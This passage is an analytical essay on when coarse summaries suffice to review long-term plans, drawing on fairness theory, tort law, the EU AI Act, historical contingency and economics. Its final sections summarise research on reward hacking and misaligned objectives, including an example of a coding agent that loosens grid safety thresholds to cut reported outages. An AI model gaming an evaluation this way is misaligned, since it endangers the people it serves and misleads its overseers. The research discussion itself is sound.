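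Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe what such forecasts achieve in a way that suits a reviewer. Nobody can check whether a particular family's chance of eviction really was 30 per cent, because the family lives through the year only once. Dwork and colleagues therefore ask whether anyone could tell the forecaster's world from the real one. In the basic version, which *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) restates formally, a tester receives a randomly chosen person $x$ and an outcome. The outcome is either the real one, $o^*$, or one drawn at random with the forecast probability, $\tilde{o}$. The forecasts pass if

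$$\big|\Pr[d(x, o^*) = 1] - \Pr[d(x, \tilde{o}) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every tester } d \text{ in } D,$$

where $D$ is a list of testers fixed in advance, each of which answers 0 or 1. If the testers can also see the forecast for the person in front of them, the standard is essentially multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues define stricter versions in which testers can examine more of the predictor, and show that the strictest ones need much more computation.

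This gives "good enough" an exact meaning, which is that the forecast passes a given list of tests. A reviewer can add a test for evictions among disabled tenants, but has to think of it first. Passing the tests shows only that people can rely on the forecast for those purposes. It doesn't show that the plan violates no one's rights, because an excellent forecast may predict many violations.

According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), Collina and colleagues showed that multicalibrated forecasts of a mean need a number of cases proportional to $\varepsilon^{-3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Reducing the error by a factor of ten therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for a single overall average. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) explains part of this requirement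 by constructing a case in which any forecaster whose forecasts were multicalibrated could also decode a hidden message exactly, which takes a lot of data.

The August paper extends the result to properties that one has to estimate in stages, such as the variance, which requires the mean first. The evidence needed grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$ with two stages and as $\varepsilon^{-5}$ with three. A reviewer who wants to know the spread of results within each group as well as the average should therefore expect to need far more evidence. The number of groups matters much less than the precision. The exponent stays the same as long as the number of groups grows no faster than some power of $1/\varepsilon$.

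None of this guarantees accuracy for any one person either. A tester who answers 1 only when the person is Marta and she has died can change the probabilities above by at most one in a million. Forecasts with any realistic $\varepsilon$ will pass that test even if they are completely wrong about her.

### How much detail courts expect people to foresee

Judges have faced a similar question in cases of negligence, in which someone causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the defendants carelessly let oil leak from a ship, and it spread across the water to a wharf. Molten metal fell from the wharf and set fire to cotton waste floating on the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The Privy Council decided that the defendants did not have to pay for the fire damage, because they neither knew nor ought to have known that the oil would burn on water. They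 could have foreseen that the oil would foul the slipways, but fire was a different kind of damage.

Two years later, the House of Lords, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), decided how precisely people must be able to foresee damage to be liable for it. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in and knocked a lamp into the hole, where escaping paraffin turned to vapour and exploded. The boy fell in and was badly burned. Experts considered such an explosion very unlikely, and the Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

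All five Law Lords disagreed. The workmen should have foreseen that a child might get burned, and, as Lord Guest put it, "An explosion is only one way in which burning can be caused." Lord Jenkins thought it would be absurd if a boy could recover damages when he set his clothes alight with the lamp but not when it exploded in his face. Lord Pearce warned against demanding too much precision, since "the facets of misadventure are innumerable". But Lord Reid accepted that if children are scalded because a ceiling falls on a tea urn, the cause is the ceiling and not the failure to move the children away.

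The extent of the harm doesn't have to be foreseeable either. Under the eggshell-skull rule, a careless person has to pay for the victim's whole injury, even if the victim was unusually fragile. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip, and the burn led to fatal cancer because the tissue was already close to becoming malignant. Lord Parker held the employer liable for the death because a burn was foreseeable.

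So courts expect people to foresee the kind of harm and the class of people at risk, but not the mechanism, the severity or the victim's name. This coarse description is often enough in practice because, when the same precaution prevents every version of an accident, simulating each version separately would not change what anyone should do. For example, a watchman at the manhole would have kept the boy away from both an ordinary fire and an explosion.

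It is hard to decide what counts as a kind of harm. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Outline answers to essay questions*, written for law students, points out that the result depends on whether a court describes the damage broadly or narrowly, and that policy may influence the choice. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotten boat lying on its land. Two teenagers jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them. The Court of Appeal thought the foreseeable accident was a child falling through the planks, and rejected the claim. The House of Lords described the risk more broadly, as children getting hurt by meddling with the boat, and allowed the claim. Unruh faces the same problem in sorting harms into kinds.

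These rules also serve a different purpose from a reviewer's. They determine who pays after an accident, and some victims, such as the wharf's owners, get nothing from the defendants. What people ought to foresee also depends on what they can find out, so a city whose AI system had calculated the chance that the oil would ignite could hardly say it didn't know of the risk.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

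European law will soon require some organisations to describe risks to people's rights in advance, at roughly the level of detail that courts use. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, they will have to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first using certain high-risk AI systems. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

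The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, and how people will oversee it. It must also list the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected", the specific risks of harm to them, and what the organisation will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. The organisation must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when the facts change. Article 27 doesn't require a list of individuals, a numerical probability or proof that nobody's rights will be violated. An assessment of the tariff decisions in the table could list women and Black applicants as two affected categories but omit Black women as a group.

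Article 27 exempts one area of high-risk use, critical infrastructure, which includes AI systems used as safety components in the water supply. A city would therefore not need this assessment for an AI system that keeps its pumps within safe limits, but it probably would need one for an AI system that decides who gets the reduced tariff.

The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the new date. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

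The same regulation lets organisations refer to sections of their data protection assessment instead of repeating them. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, warns that this could become a shortcut that reduces the fundamental rights assessment to data protection. An applicant who loses the reduced tariff because of a biased model may have no complaint about how the city stored her data. Much will depend on the official questionnaire, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft.

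Advice for researchers goes further than the text of the law. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note that is not official guidance, sets out a method for EU-funded projects. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the Commission's method for such projects rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately. It uses no numerical scores and doesn't average across rights, so a gain in privacy can't hide a loss of fair treatment. But a single rating for "non-discrimination" could still average over people, and the 60 per cent in every margin of the table would then look reassuring.

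The complaints procedure may be the most useful part of Article 27 for people whom the categories miss. A Black woman who appeals after being refused gives the city a case that was not visible in its group figures, and a few such appeals would be enough to prompt a search. Appeals can remedy a wrong tariff, which the city can correct and backdate, but not a fatal dose of disinfectant.

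## Can a small detail change the fate of an institution or a society?

An appeals procedure protects people only as long as there is an office to hear the appeals and a government that obeys its rulings. Whether the office still exists in thirty years is a very coarse-grained fact, but it may depend on small details. A few hundred votes or one person's heart attack may decide who governs, and the new government may keep the office or close it.

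Luck averages out over millions of independent lives, but not if one person can change the conditions everyone else lives under. Historians have long argued about how often this happens. Thomas Carlyle thought that a few great individuals determine the course of history, while Tolstoy thought that events are beyond anyone's control and are merely named after such people. In a few cases, chance decided who won or who died, and social scientists have measured the difference it made.

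### A ballot in Palm Beach County

In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush beat Al Gore in Florida by 537 votes, out of about 5.8 million cast for the two. Florida's 25 electoral votes made him president. In Palm Beach County, the elections supervisor had spread the candidates' names over two facing columns, reportedly to make the type larger. Voters punched a hole in a strip between the columns. Gore's name was second on the left, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party, whose name was first on the right. This layout became known as the butterfly ballot.

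*The Butterfly Did It*, by Wand, Shotts and colleagues, estimates how many people voted for Buchanan by mistake. Absentee voters in the county used a different ballot, so their votes indicate how much support he had. Among people who voted for the Democratic Senate candidate, 1.7 in 1,000 absentee voters and 10.2 in 1,000 election-day voters chose Buchanan. The difference of 8.5 in 1,000, applied to 269,835 election-day voters, comes to about 2,300 mistaken votes. Nearly 90 per cent of the absentee voters in this comparison chose Gore, so the paper concludes that the ballot lost him at least 2,000 votes, almost four times Bush's margin.

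They also checked whether Buchanan was simply more popular with people who voted on election day. No other county in Florida had a significant gap between his absentee and election-day shares. In Palm Beach County, supporters of the Reform Party's Senate candidate, who had more reason to want Buchanan, were no more likely to vote for him on the butterfly ballot. The researchers had been unpaid expert witnesses in a lawsuit over the ballot, but several separate comparisons support their conclusion.

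The standard for reading unclear marks on ballots could also have changed the result. Wand and colleagues cite the *Miami Herald*'s inspection of ballots that the machines had failed to count. Gore won by 332 and 242 votes under two standards, and Bush won by 407 and 152 under two others. If Bush had been ahead by one percentage point, or about 58,000 votes, neither the layout nor the counting standard would have changed who won.

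A small trial of the ballot could have revealed the flaw without a simulation of the election. At 8.5 mistakes per 1,000, a trial with 350 of the county's Democratic voters would have had a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one mistake. But a reviewer who read only that the ballot listed every candidate in large type would have had no reason to ask for a trial. A legal check would not have caught the problem either, since Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the ballot was not illegal.

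### Leaders who die in office

The Florida figures indicate who would have won with a clearer ballot, but not how different the country would have been under Gore. Leaders' effects are hard to measure because economic conditions affect who stays in power. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) therefore studies leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. It covers the 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000 for which there was enough data.

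For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after. Growth fluctuates anyway, so they measured whether the changes were larger than the usual fluctuations would produce. In simplified form, their statistic is

$$J = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\frac{(\text{growth after}_z - \text{growth before}_z)^2}{2\sigma_z^2/T},$$

where $Z$ is the number of deaths, $T$ is five years and $\sigma_z^2$ is the ordinary year-to-year variance of growth in that country. If leaders make no difference, $J$ should be close to 1. The actual value was 1.31. Jones and Olken calculate from it that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country about 16 per cent richer after a decade.

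Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after his death. But growth slowed after some other leaders' deaths, and the average change across all 57 deaths was almost zero. A leader's age and years in office did not help predict whether growth would rise or fall. Someone forecasting the economy of a country with an ailing ruler should therefore give a wider range, but has no general reason to raise or lower its midpoint.

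The effect came from autocracies, where $J$ was 1.62 and a one-standard-deviation difference between leaders changed annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. In democracies, Jones and Olken found no detectable change in growth after a leader's death. Among autocracies, the effect was particularly strong in those without political parties and absent in those with them. This fits the view, which Jones and Olken trace to the sociologist Max Weber, that individuals matter most where institutions are weak.

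Easterly and Pennings dispute the contrast between democracies and non-democracies. In their analysis, leaders of non-democratic countries are no more likely than leaders of democracies to have a statistically significant effect on growth. The original result for democracies is also based on only 22 leaders' deaths, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Assassination attempts provide another test. They often happen during a crisis, so countries where someone tries to kill the leader already differ from other countries. But once an attacker has fired a gun or set off a bomb, whether the leader dies may depend on something trivial. In November 1939, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Hitler had left. Fog had kept him from flying back to Berlin, so he had finished his speech early to catch a train.

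Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* compares successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. It finds that, on average, the assassination of an autocrat led to a lasting move towards democracy. Whether an attempt succeeded also affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts. The paper concludes that "small sources of randomness can have a pronounced effect on history".

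Some of this difference may come from the failed attempts, for example if autocrats who survive an attack arrest their opponents. The comparison also gives only an average effect, so no one can use it to predict what will happen after a particular assassination. The 2005 study found no unusual change in civil or foreign wars after natural deaths, but wars are so rare that 57 deaths might have been too few to show a change.

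### Firms too large to average out

Macroeconomists have usually looked for causes that affect all firms at once, and they have had a good reason to ignore what happens to individual firms. In an economy with $N$ equally large firms whose output varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, total output varies by only $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) gives the example of a million firms with a $\sigma$ of 12 per cent a year. Total output would then vary by 0.012 per cent, while real economies fluctuate by about 1 per cent.

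Gabaix argues that the mistake is to treat firms as similar in size. If firm $i$ accounts for a share $s_i$ of output, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

Squaring the shares gives the largest firms most of the weight. The sizes of American firms have a heavy tail, meaning that very large firms are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. There are roughly half as many firms above \$2 billion as above \$1 billion, and a quarter as many above \$4 billion. Gabaix proves that with this distribution volatility shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln N$ instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$. Going from a million firms to 100 million would reduce fluctuations by only a quarter, whereas the old formula predicts a tenfold reduction. For the United States in 2008, his formula gives fluctuations in productivity of about 0.6 per cent, before counting any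 mechanism that might amplify them.

To test this, Gabaix had to separate shocks to large firms from shocks that affect all firms. In his example, one firm produces half of an economy's output and grows by 6 per cent, while a million tiny firms barely grow. Total output rises by 3 per cent. A common cause would have lifted the small firms too, so the growth almost certainly started in the large one. Gabaix applied similar reasoning to the 100 largest American firms outside oil, energy and finance, using data from 1951 to 2008. He took the growth in each firm's sales per worker, subtracted the group's average, weighted the result by the firm's size and added up the results. This total accounted for about one-third of the fluctuations in US output growth.

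He calls these results provisional. A large firm will wrongly look like the source if it reacts to a common cause more strongly than its size and industry would predict. But some individual cases are clear. Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth in 2000. In December 2004, a single \$24 billion dividend from Microsoft raised the growth of personal income in the United States from 0.6 to 3.7 per cent. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) find that shocks to large firms help explain why smaller countries and those more open to trade have more volatile economies.

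A forecaster can follow a hundred firms much more easily than several million. In Gabaix's data, past shocks to the top 100 firms improved forecasts of the next year's growth, even when the forecasts also used interest rates and measures of oil and monetary shocks. A summary of a national plan could include a page on such firms, but not the decisions their boards will make in ten years' time.

### When sales are a good enough summary

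A theorem published by Charles Hulten in 1978 gives a simple answer to how much one producer matters. In an efficient economy, the effect of small changes in productivity is

$$d\log \text{TFP} = \sum_i \lambda_i\, d\log A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the productivity of producer $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its sales divided by the country's GDP. TFP, or total factor productivity, is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. If a producer's sales equal 4 per cent of GDP and its productivity falls by 1 per cent, the country loses 0.04 per cent of its output. Once a forecaster knows the producer's sales, it makes no difference who its customers are or whether they could buy elsewhere.

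Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and electricity production have similar sales, at roughly 4 per cent of US GDP each. By Hulten's formula, equal shocks to them do equal damage, but losing much of the electricity supply would surely be far worse. The formula is only a first approximation that gets less accurate as shocks grow. When something essential becomes scarce, its price rises so much that people spend a larger share of their income on it. Its sales then rise as a share of GDP, so each further loss does more damage than the last.

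Baqaee and Farhi estimate the size of this error for the oil shocks of the 1970s. Sales of crude oil rose from 1.8 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 per cent in 1979, while production fell by about 13 per cent relative to its trend. With the 1972 share, the formula gives a loss of $1.8\% \times 13\%$, or 0.23 per cent of world output. With the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7 per cent, the loss is 0.61 per cent. They admit that one could quibble with the figure of 13 per cent, but using the average share would nearly triple the estimate whatever the size of the shock.

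Water is an even clearer case than oil. If water bills come to 1 per cent of a city's spending, Hulten's formula may work well for a slightly less efficient pumping station. But a city without any water would lose far more than the 1 per cent of output that the formula implies.

Baqaee and Farhi note that products from firms in the same industry tend to be good substitutes, which softens a bad shock to one firm. A very large firm with close rivals may therefore matter less to the economy than its sales suggest, while a small industry that everyone depends on may matter more. In their simulations of the American economy, good and bad shocks to industries were equally likely and equally large, but they caused severe slumps without equally large booms. The average loss was greater when workers could not move between industries.

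A shock to one sector can also spread along supply chains to its customers, then to their customers, and so on, which *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* calls "cascade effects". But the paper finds that, even in a sparse supply network, independent shocks to sectors cause sizable fluctuations in the whole economy only if some sectors are far more important as suppliers than others.

### Necessity and contingency as matters of degree

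In *Historical contingency* (1997), Yemima Ben-Menahem proposes that an outcome is more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. For example, two raindrops that land a few centimetres apart on either side of a mountain ridge may end up in different seas, while two that land kilometres apart in the same valley will reach the same river.

This definition separates contingency from chance. Wind may randomly change where in the valley a drop lands, but the drop will still reach the river. A drop on the ridge may follow exact physical laws all the way down, yet a tiny push would have sent it to the other sea. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* makes a similar point about history, that we were bound to end up where we are if most of the paths that were once possible lead here, even in a world that is not deterministic.

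Whether an outcome is contingent also depends on how one describes it, a theme Ben-Menahem takes up again in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009). "Bush won Florida by 537 votes" would be false if one more person had voted. "Bush won Florida" depended on a few hundred votes, and "the winner was a Republican or a Democrat" would have been true under almost any ballot. Coarser descriptions are usually more stable, but who became president also depended on those few hundred votes.

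An outcome can be contingent without having large effects. The median voter theorem, an old result in political science, gives one reason. If two candidates compete for the same voters in the middle, they have an incentive to offer similar policies, so a small error in the count could change the winner without changing much of what the government does. But real politicians have more freedom than the theorem implies. Jones and Olken cite evidence that legislators vote partly according to their own views and party.

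Their own study provides some evidence that national policy can stay much the same when a leader dies. Inflation changed after the deaths of autocrats but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. For government spending and trade policy, the evidence of any change was at best ambiguous. A democratic leader's successor usually has to work with the same legislature and win over the same voters, which may be why policy stays similar. But a successor could still make changes that don't affect growth or inflation, such as abolishing the city's appeals office.

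### What makes a small cause decisive

A near-tie makes an outcome depend on small causes for a short time. The butterfly ballot was decisive because the votes for Bush and Gore were almost equal, and the same mistakes would not have changed the result of most elections. Concentrated power makes outcomes depend on small causes for longer. Where one person can decide policy for millions of people, anything that affects that person can affect all of them, including fog over Munich. When a few firms are far larger than the rest, events at one of them can similarly affect the whole economy, even though no one has formal authority over it.

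Feedback can make a small cause decisive even if everyone starts with equal influence, as when early downloads made some songs in the Music Lab experiment far more popular than others. Suppose that one household in the city refuses to pay its water bill, and that each household that refuses persuades $r$ others on average. If $r$ is below 1, the expected number of refusals is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r},$$

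which is 2 when $r$ is 0.5 and 10 when $r$ is 0.9. Above 1, the boycott can spread until the people it reaches have mostly made up their minds already.

In a simple model of a city of 400,000 households, where anyone may influence anyone else at random, the boycott has about an 82 per cent chance of dying out early if $r$ is 1.1. Otherwise, it spreads to about 70,000 households, which could bankrupt the utility. The average is about 12,000 refusals, a number that will almost certainly not occur. A reviewer given only this average would prepare for the wrong thing, so a summary should give both outcomes and their odds.

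To predict the outcome, a forecaster would need to know who talks to whom in the first few weeks. Estimating $r$ is much easier, since a survey or earlier boycotts might show roughly how many people each refusal persuades. But the estimate has to be precise when $r$ is near 1, because an $r$ of 0.9 leads to about ten refusals, while 1.1 may lead to tens of thousands.

A small detail can change the result of an election when the vote is nearly tied. Suppose a forecaster predicts the Republican lead in a state the size of Florida with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and an undiscovered flaw in the ballot will reduce the Democrat's total by 2,000 votes. The flaw decides the election only if the Republican would otherwise have lost by fewer than 2,000 votes.

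| Forecast Republican lead without the flaw | Chance that the flaw decides the election |
|---|---|
| 0 points | About 1 in 150 |
| 4 points | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 10 points | About 1 in 40 million |

Even in the closest case, learning about the flaw in advance would lower the Democrat's estimated chance of winning only from 50 to 49.3 per cent. A detail can decide an outcome and still be almost useless for forecasting it, because many other unknown details could move just as many votes. An official who could fix the ballot should still do so, because the fix costs little and an election should not depend on the ballot's layout.

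Small yearly risks also add up over a long plan. If the appeals office has a 1 per cent chance of closing each year, it has a 26 per cent chance of closing within thirty years. A reviewer may never learn which election or death would lead to the closure, but can ask who has the power to close the office. If a mayor can do it with a signature, the office's future depends on every close mayoral election in that time. If closing it also takes a two-thirds vote of the council, a few hundred misread ballots are much less likely to be enough to close it.

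## Does a summary still suffice when a capable planner has chosen the plan?

The flaw in Palm Beach County's ballot was an accident, but a planner that searches through thousands of plans for the one with the best summary can systematically choose plans with such flaws, like the planner that bought rusty pumps. *The Pointers Problem* opens with an example in which an AI trying to learn what Wentworth values shows him pictures from different possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. Unless the AI already knows that this matters, the pictures probably won't show it, and he will rank that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. If the pictures from a few worlds include news broadcasts of mass graves, he will rank those worlds low. The AI may then conclude that he prefers genocides to be "under-the-radar".

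That conclusion fits the rankings. Wentworth argues that the AI is optimising his estimate of how good a world is, so it favours anything that makes the estimate too high, including a lack of news about bad events.

He argues that it would not be enough for the AI to describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those instead, because people lack the time and knowledge to work out the consequences themselves. Some actions might not even fit their picture of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted that of premodern thinkers.

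### Five goods and a report on four

A small model shows how much an omission can cost when the planner optimises the report. A planner divides 100 units of effort among five goods. A good that gets $e$ units is worth $\sqrt{e}$, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The reviewer's report covers only four of the goods. The true value $V$ and the reported score $S$ are

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\sqrt{e_i}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\sqrt{e_i}, \qquad \text{with } \sum_{i=1}^{5} e_i = 100.$$

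If the planner splits its effort evenly across the five goods, each gets 20 units. The true value is then 22.4, the highest possible, and the score is 17.9. A planner that maximises the score puts 25 units into each of the four reported goods and nothing into the fifth. The score rises to 20, while the true value falls to 20.

The score is a fair guide to true value among plans that nobody has optimised. If every way of dividing the effort is equally likely, the correlation between the two is 0.45. The average random plan has a score of 16.3 and a true value of 20.3, which is slightly better than the true value of the plan with the best possible report. A reviewer who had tested the report on hundreds of random plans would have been right to find it useful, but could not have inferred that it would work for the optimised plan.

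Most of the damage happens at the end of the search. The table shows the effect of the planner moving effort from the fifth good to the other four.

| Units for the unreported good | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 19.0 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| 1 | 19.9 | 20.9 |
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Taking the first 15 units away from the fifth good raises the score by 1.6 and lowers the true value by only 0.6, while taking the last unit raises the score by 0.1 and lowers the true value by 0.9. A planner that stops once the score is good enough therefore does much less harm than one that maximizes it.

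The loss also grows with the number of goods the report omits. If a report covers $K$ out of $N$ goods, the best plan is worth $10\sqrt{N}$ and the plan with the best report is worth $10\sqrt{K}$. Choosing the plan with the best report therefore loses at most 11 per cent of the possible value when the report covers four goods out of five, but can lose 80 per cent when it covers four out of a hundred.

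### When the omitted good can fall without limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general and more alarming result. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and are always better off with more of any of them, but the robot's objective includes only some. Resources are limited, so the robot can't raise every attribute indefinitely, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot pursues its objective as far as it can, gives no weight to anything else, and never receives a new objective.

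If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be disastrous. In the five-goods model, the fifth good can't be worth less than zero, so the loss from neglecting it completely is only 2.4 units.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no such limit. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. When both hold, the robot eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, however low. This would happen in the five-goods model if each good were worth $\ln e$ instead of $\sqrt{e}$. The score would gain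 only $4\ln(25/20)$, or 0.89, while the value of the fifth good would fall towards minus infinity. The catastrophic conclusion therefore depends on the report omitting something people can't survive without, such as a city's drinking water rather than its fountains.

Their own example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. This is the five-goods model with one good fewer, with each attribute corresponding to $\sqrt{e}$. The best possible result is 5 for each attribute, or 20 in total. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two rise to 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total is 14.1. Leaving out any other pair would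 reduce the total by the same amount.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the robot has to keep every attribute the objective omits at its present level, any gain in the score is a real gain, but the robot needs to know what people left out. Alternatively, people can revise the objective regularly. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly, never wastes resources, and always works on the attributes people currently care about most. Without the assumption about waste, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately.

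In the five-goods model, a reviewer who saw that the fifth good had dropped to five units would add it to the next report, because an extra unit would help more than twice as much there as elsewhere. But this works only if the reviewer can see the fifth good between reports and act on what they see. A reviewer who approves a thirty-year water plan once can't do either. A city could instead approve the plan five years at a time and ask residents in between what has got worse.

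### How hard the planner searches

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models optimisation by considering only the cases in which the measure exceeds a threshold, and then raising the threshold. In the strong form of the law, the true goal falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that further optimisation stays useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the measure's error, but becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become more common.

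Rare large errors are enough to produce the effect. Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The summary is exactly right about most plans, but it overstates the value of one plan in a thousand by 10, regardless of that plan's true value.

| Lowest score the reviewer accepts | Average true value of the plans that pass |
|---|---|
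| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 |

When the reviewer accepts any plan that scores above 2, about 96 per cent of the plans that pass have accurate summaries. When the threshold is 5, almost none do, because only one plan in 3.5 million is truly that good. Beyond a certain point, then, raising the threshold leads the reviewer to accept worse plans.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much people would have to specify in advance to make an extremely capable planner safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and measure how many bits of information about people's true preferences such an objective contains. Under their assumptions, a safe objective needs at least

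$$\frac{1}{p} \times D \text{ bits}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the planner could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. $D$ depends on how far below the safety threshold the results would fall if the planner pursued an arbitrary objective. If an arbitrary objective gives results of about 0.001 on a scale where safety requires 0.5, then $D$ is about 4 bits. With a $p$ of one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits. It needs this many because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be possible, so it has to rank a very long list of alternatives correctly.

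This result assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues then relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into classes whose members are all equally good, which is the first condition for a summary to suffice. In this version, $p$ is the chance of reaching the easiest class. If "every household has safe water" were such a class, and the planner had an even chance of being able to reach it, the minimum would drop from 4 billion bits to 8. This removes the result's reason for thinking the task is hopeless, though 8 bits is only a minimum and may not be enough.

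Marklund and colleagues doubt that classes of outcomes help so much. They assume that a planner able to bring about one outcome in a class could bring about any of them, which makes a class no easier to reach than a single outcome. They call this assumption extreme, and it is implausible for broad classes, since a utility company can supply every household without being able to choose which valve sticks on which afternoon. Their theorems are therefore much more worrying if people value fine-grained outcomes than if they value broad, reachable classes that someone can describe correctly.

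They also show that a planner with limited capability can improve on the present even with a crude objective. In their illustration, a coding agent runs an electricity grid's software and gets credit for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a highly capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. An agent acting at random would struggle to get any software change accepted.

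A planner may also care partly about the report and partly about the true value. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses a parameter $\lambda$ for how far the evaluation, rather than people's real aims, drives an AI system's behaviour. In the five-goods model, the planner gives the unreported good a weight of $1-\lambda$ and each of the others a weight of 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the unreported good gets nothing, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ it gets 5.9 units and the true value is 21.8. So a planner that half shares the reviewer's aims avoids more than three-quarters of the loss. Wang and Huang prove that an unevaluated good never gets more than its ideal share of effort, whatever the training method. They add that the loss is smaller when work on a measured good also improves an unmeasured one.

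They also argue that evaluation falls behind as AI systems gain more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. If every tool and every pair needs checking, a system with 10 tools has 55 aspects to check and one with 100 tools has 5,050. Evaluators who cover five aspects per tool would check 91 per cent of the first system's aspects and 10 per cent of the second's. This calculation counts all aspects equally, though many of the interactions may hardly matter.

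Wang and Huang argue that one overall score could not solve this, because a single number gives the system only one dimension of feedback. But in the five-goods model, a planner maximising a single number equal to the total value of all five goods would choose the even split. A single number can be safe to optimise, provided that everything important affects it in the right proportion.

### Billions of variables that nobody has to value

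*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposes a way to limit an AI's effects on things people forgot to mention. The world would be described by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody has to care about these variables for their own sake, or even measure them precisely. The idea is that an AI could hardly do anything drastic without disturbing some of them.

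The AI then maximises $u - \mu R$, where $u$ is how well it does its task, $\mu$ is a weight and $R$ is a penalty for its impact:

$$R = \max_V \big|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)\big|.$$

$X$ means someone switched the AI on, $\neg X$ means it stayed off, and $V$ is a list of values for all the variables. The signal that switches on the AI passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failing, so that $\neg X$ is a real possibility.

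An effect counts towards $R$ only if the AI could have predicted it. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of this, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who governs, but they don't consider it high-impact, because many other trivial things could have swung the election. Knowing beforehand that the AI was on would not have changed the probability of Alice winning. But if the AI could predict how the voter would react to apricots, Alice's victory would count as part of its impact. So the more an AI can predict, the more of its effects count towards $R$.

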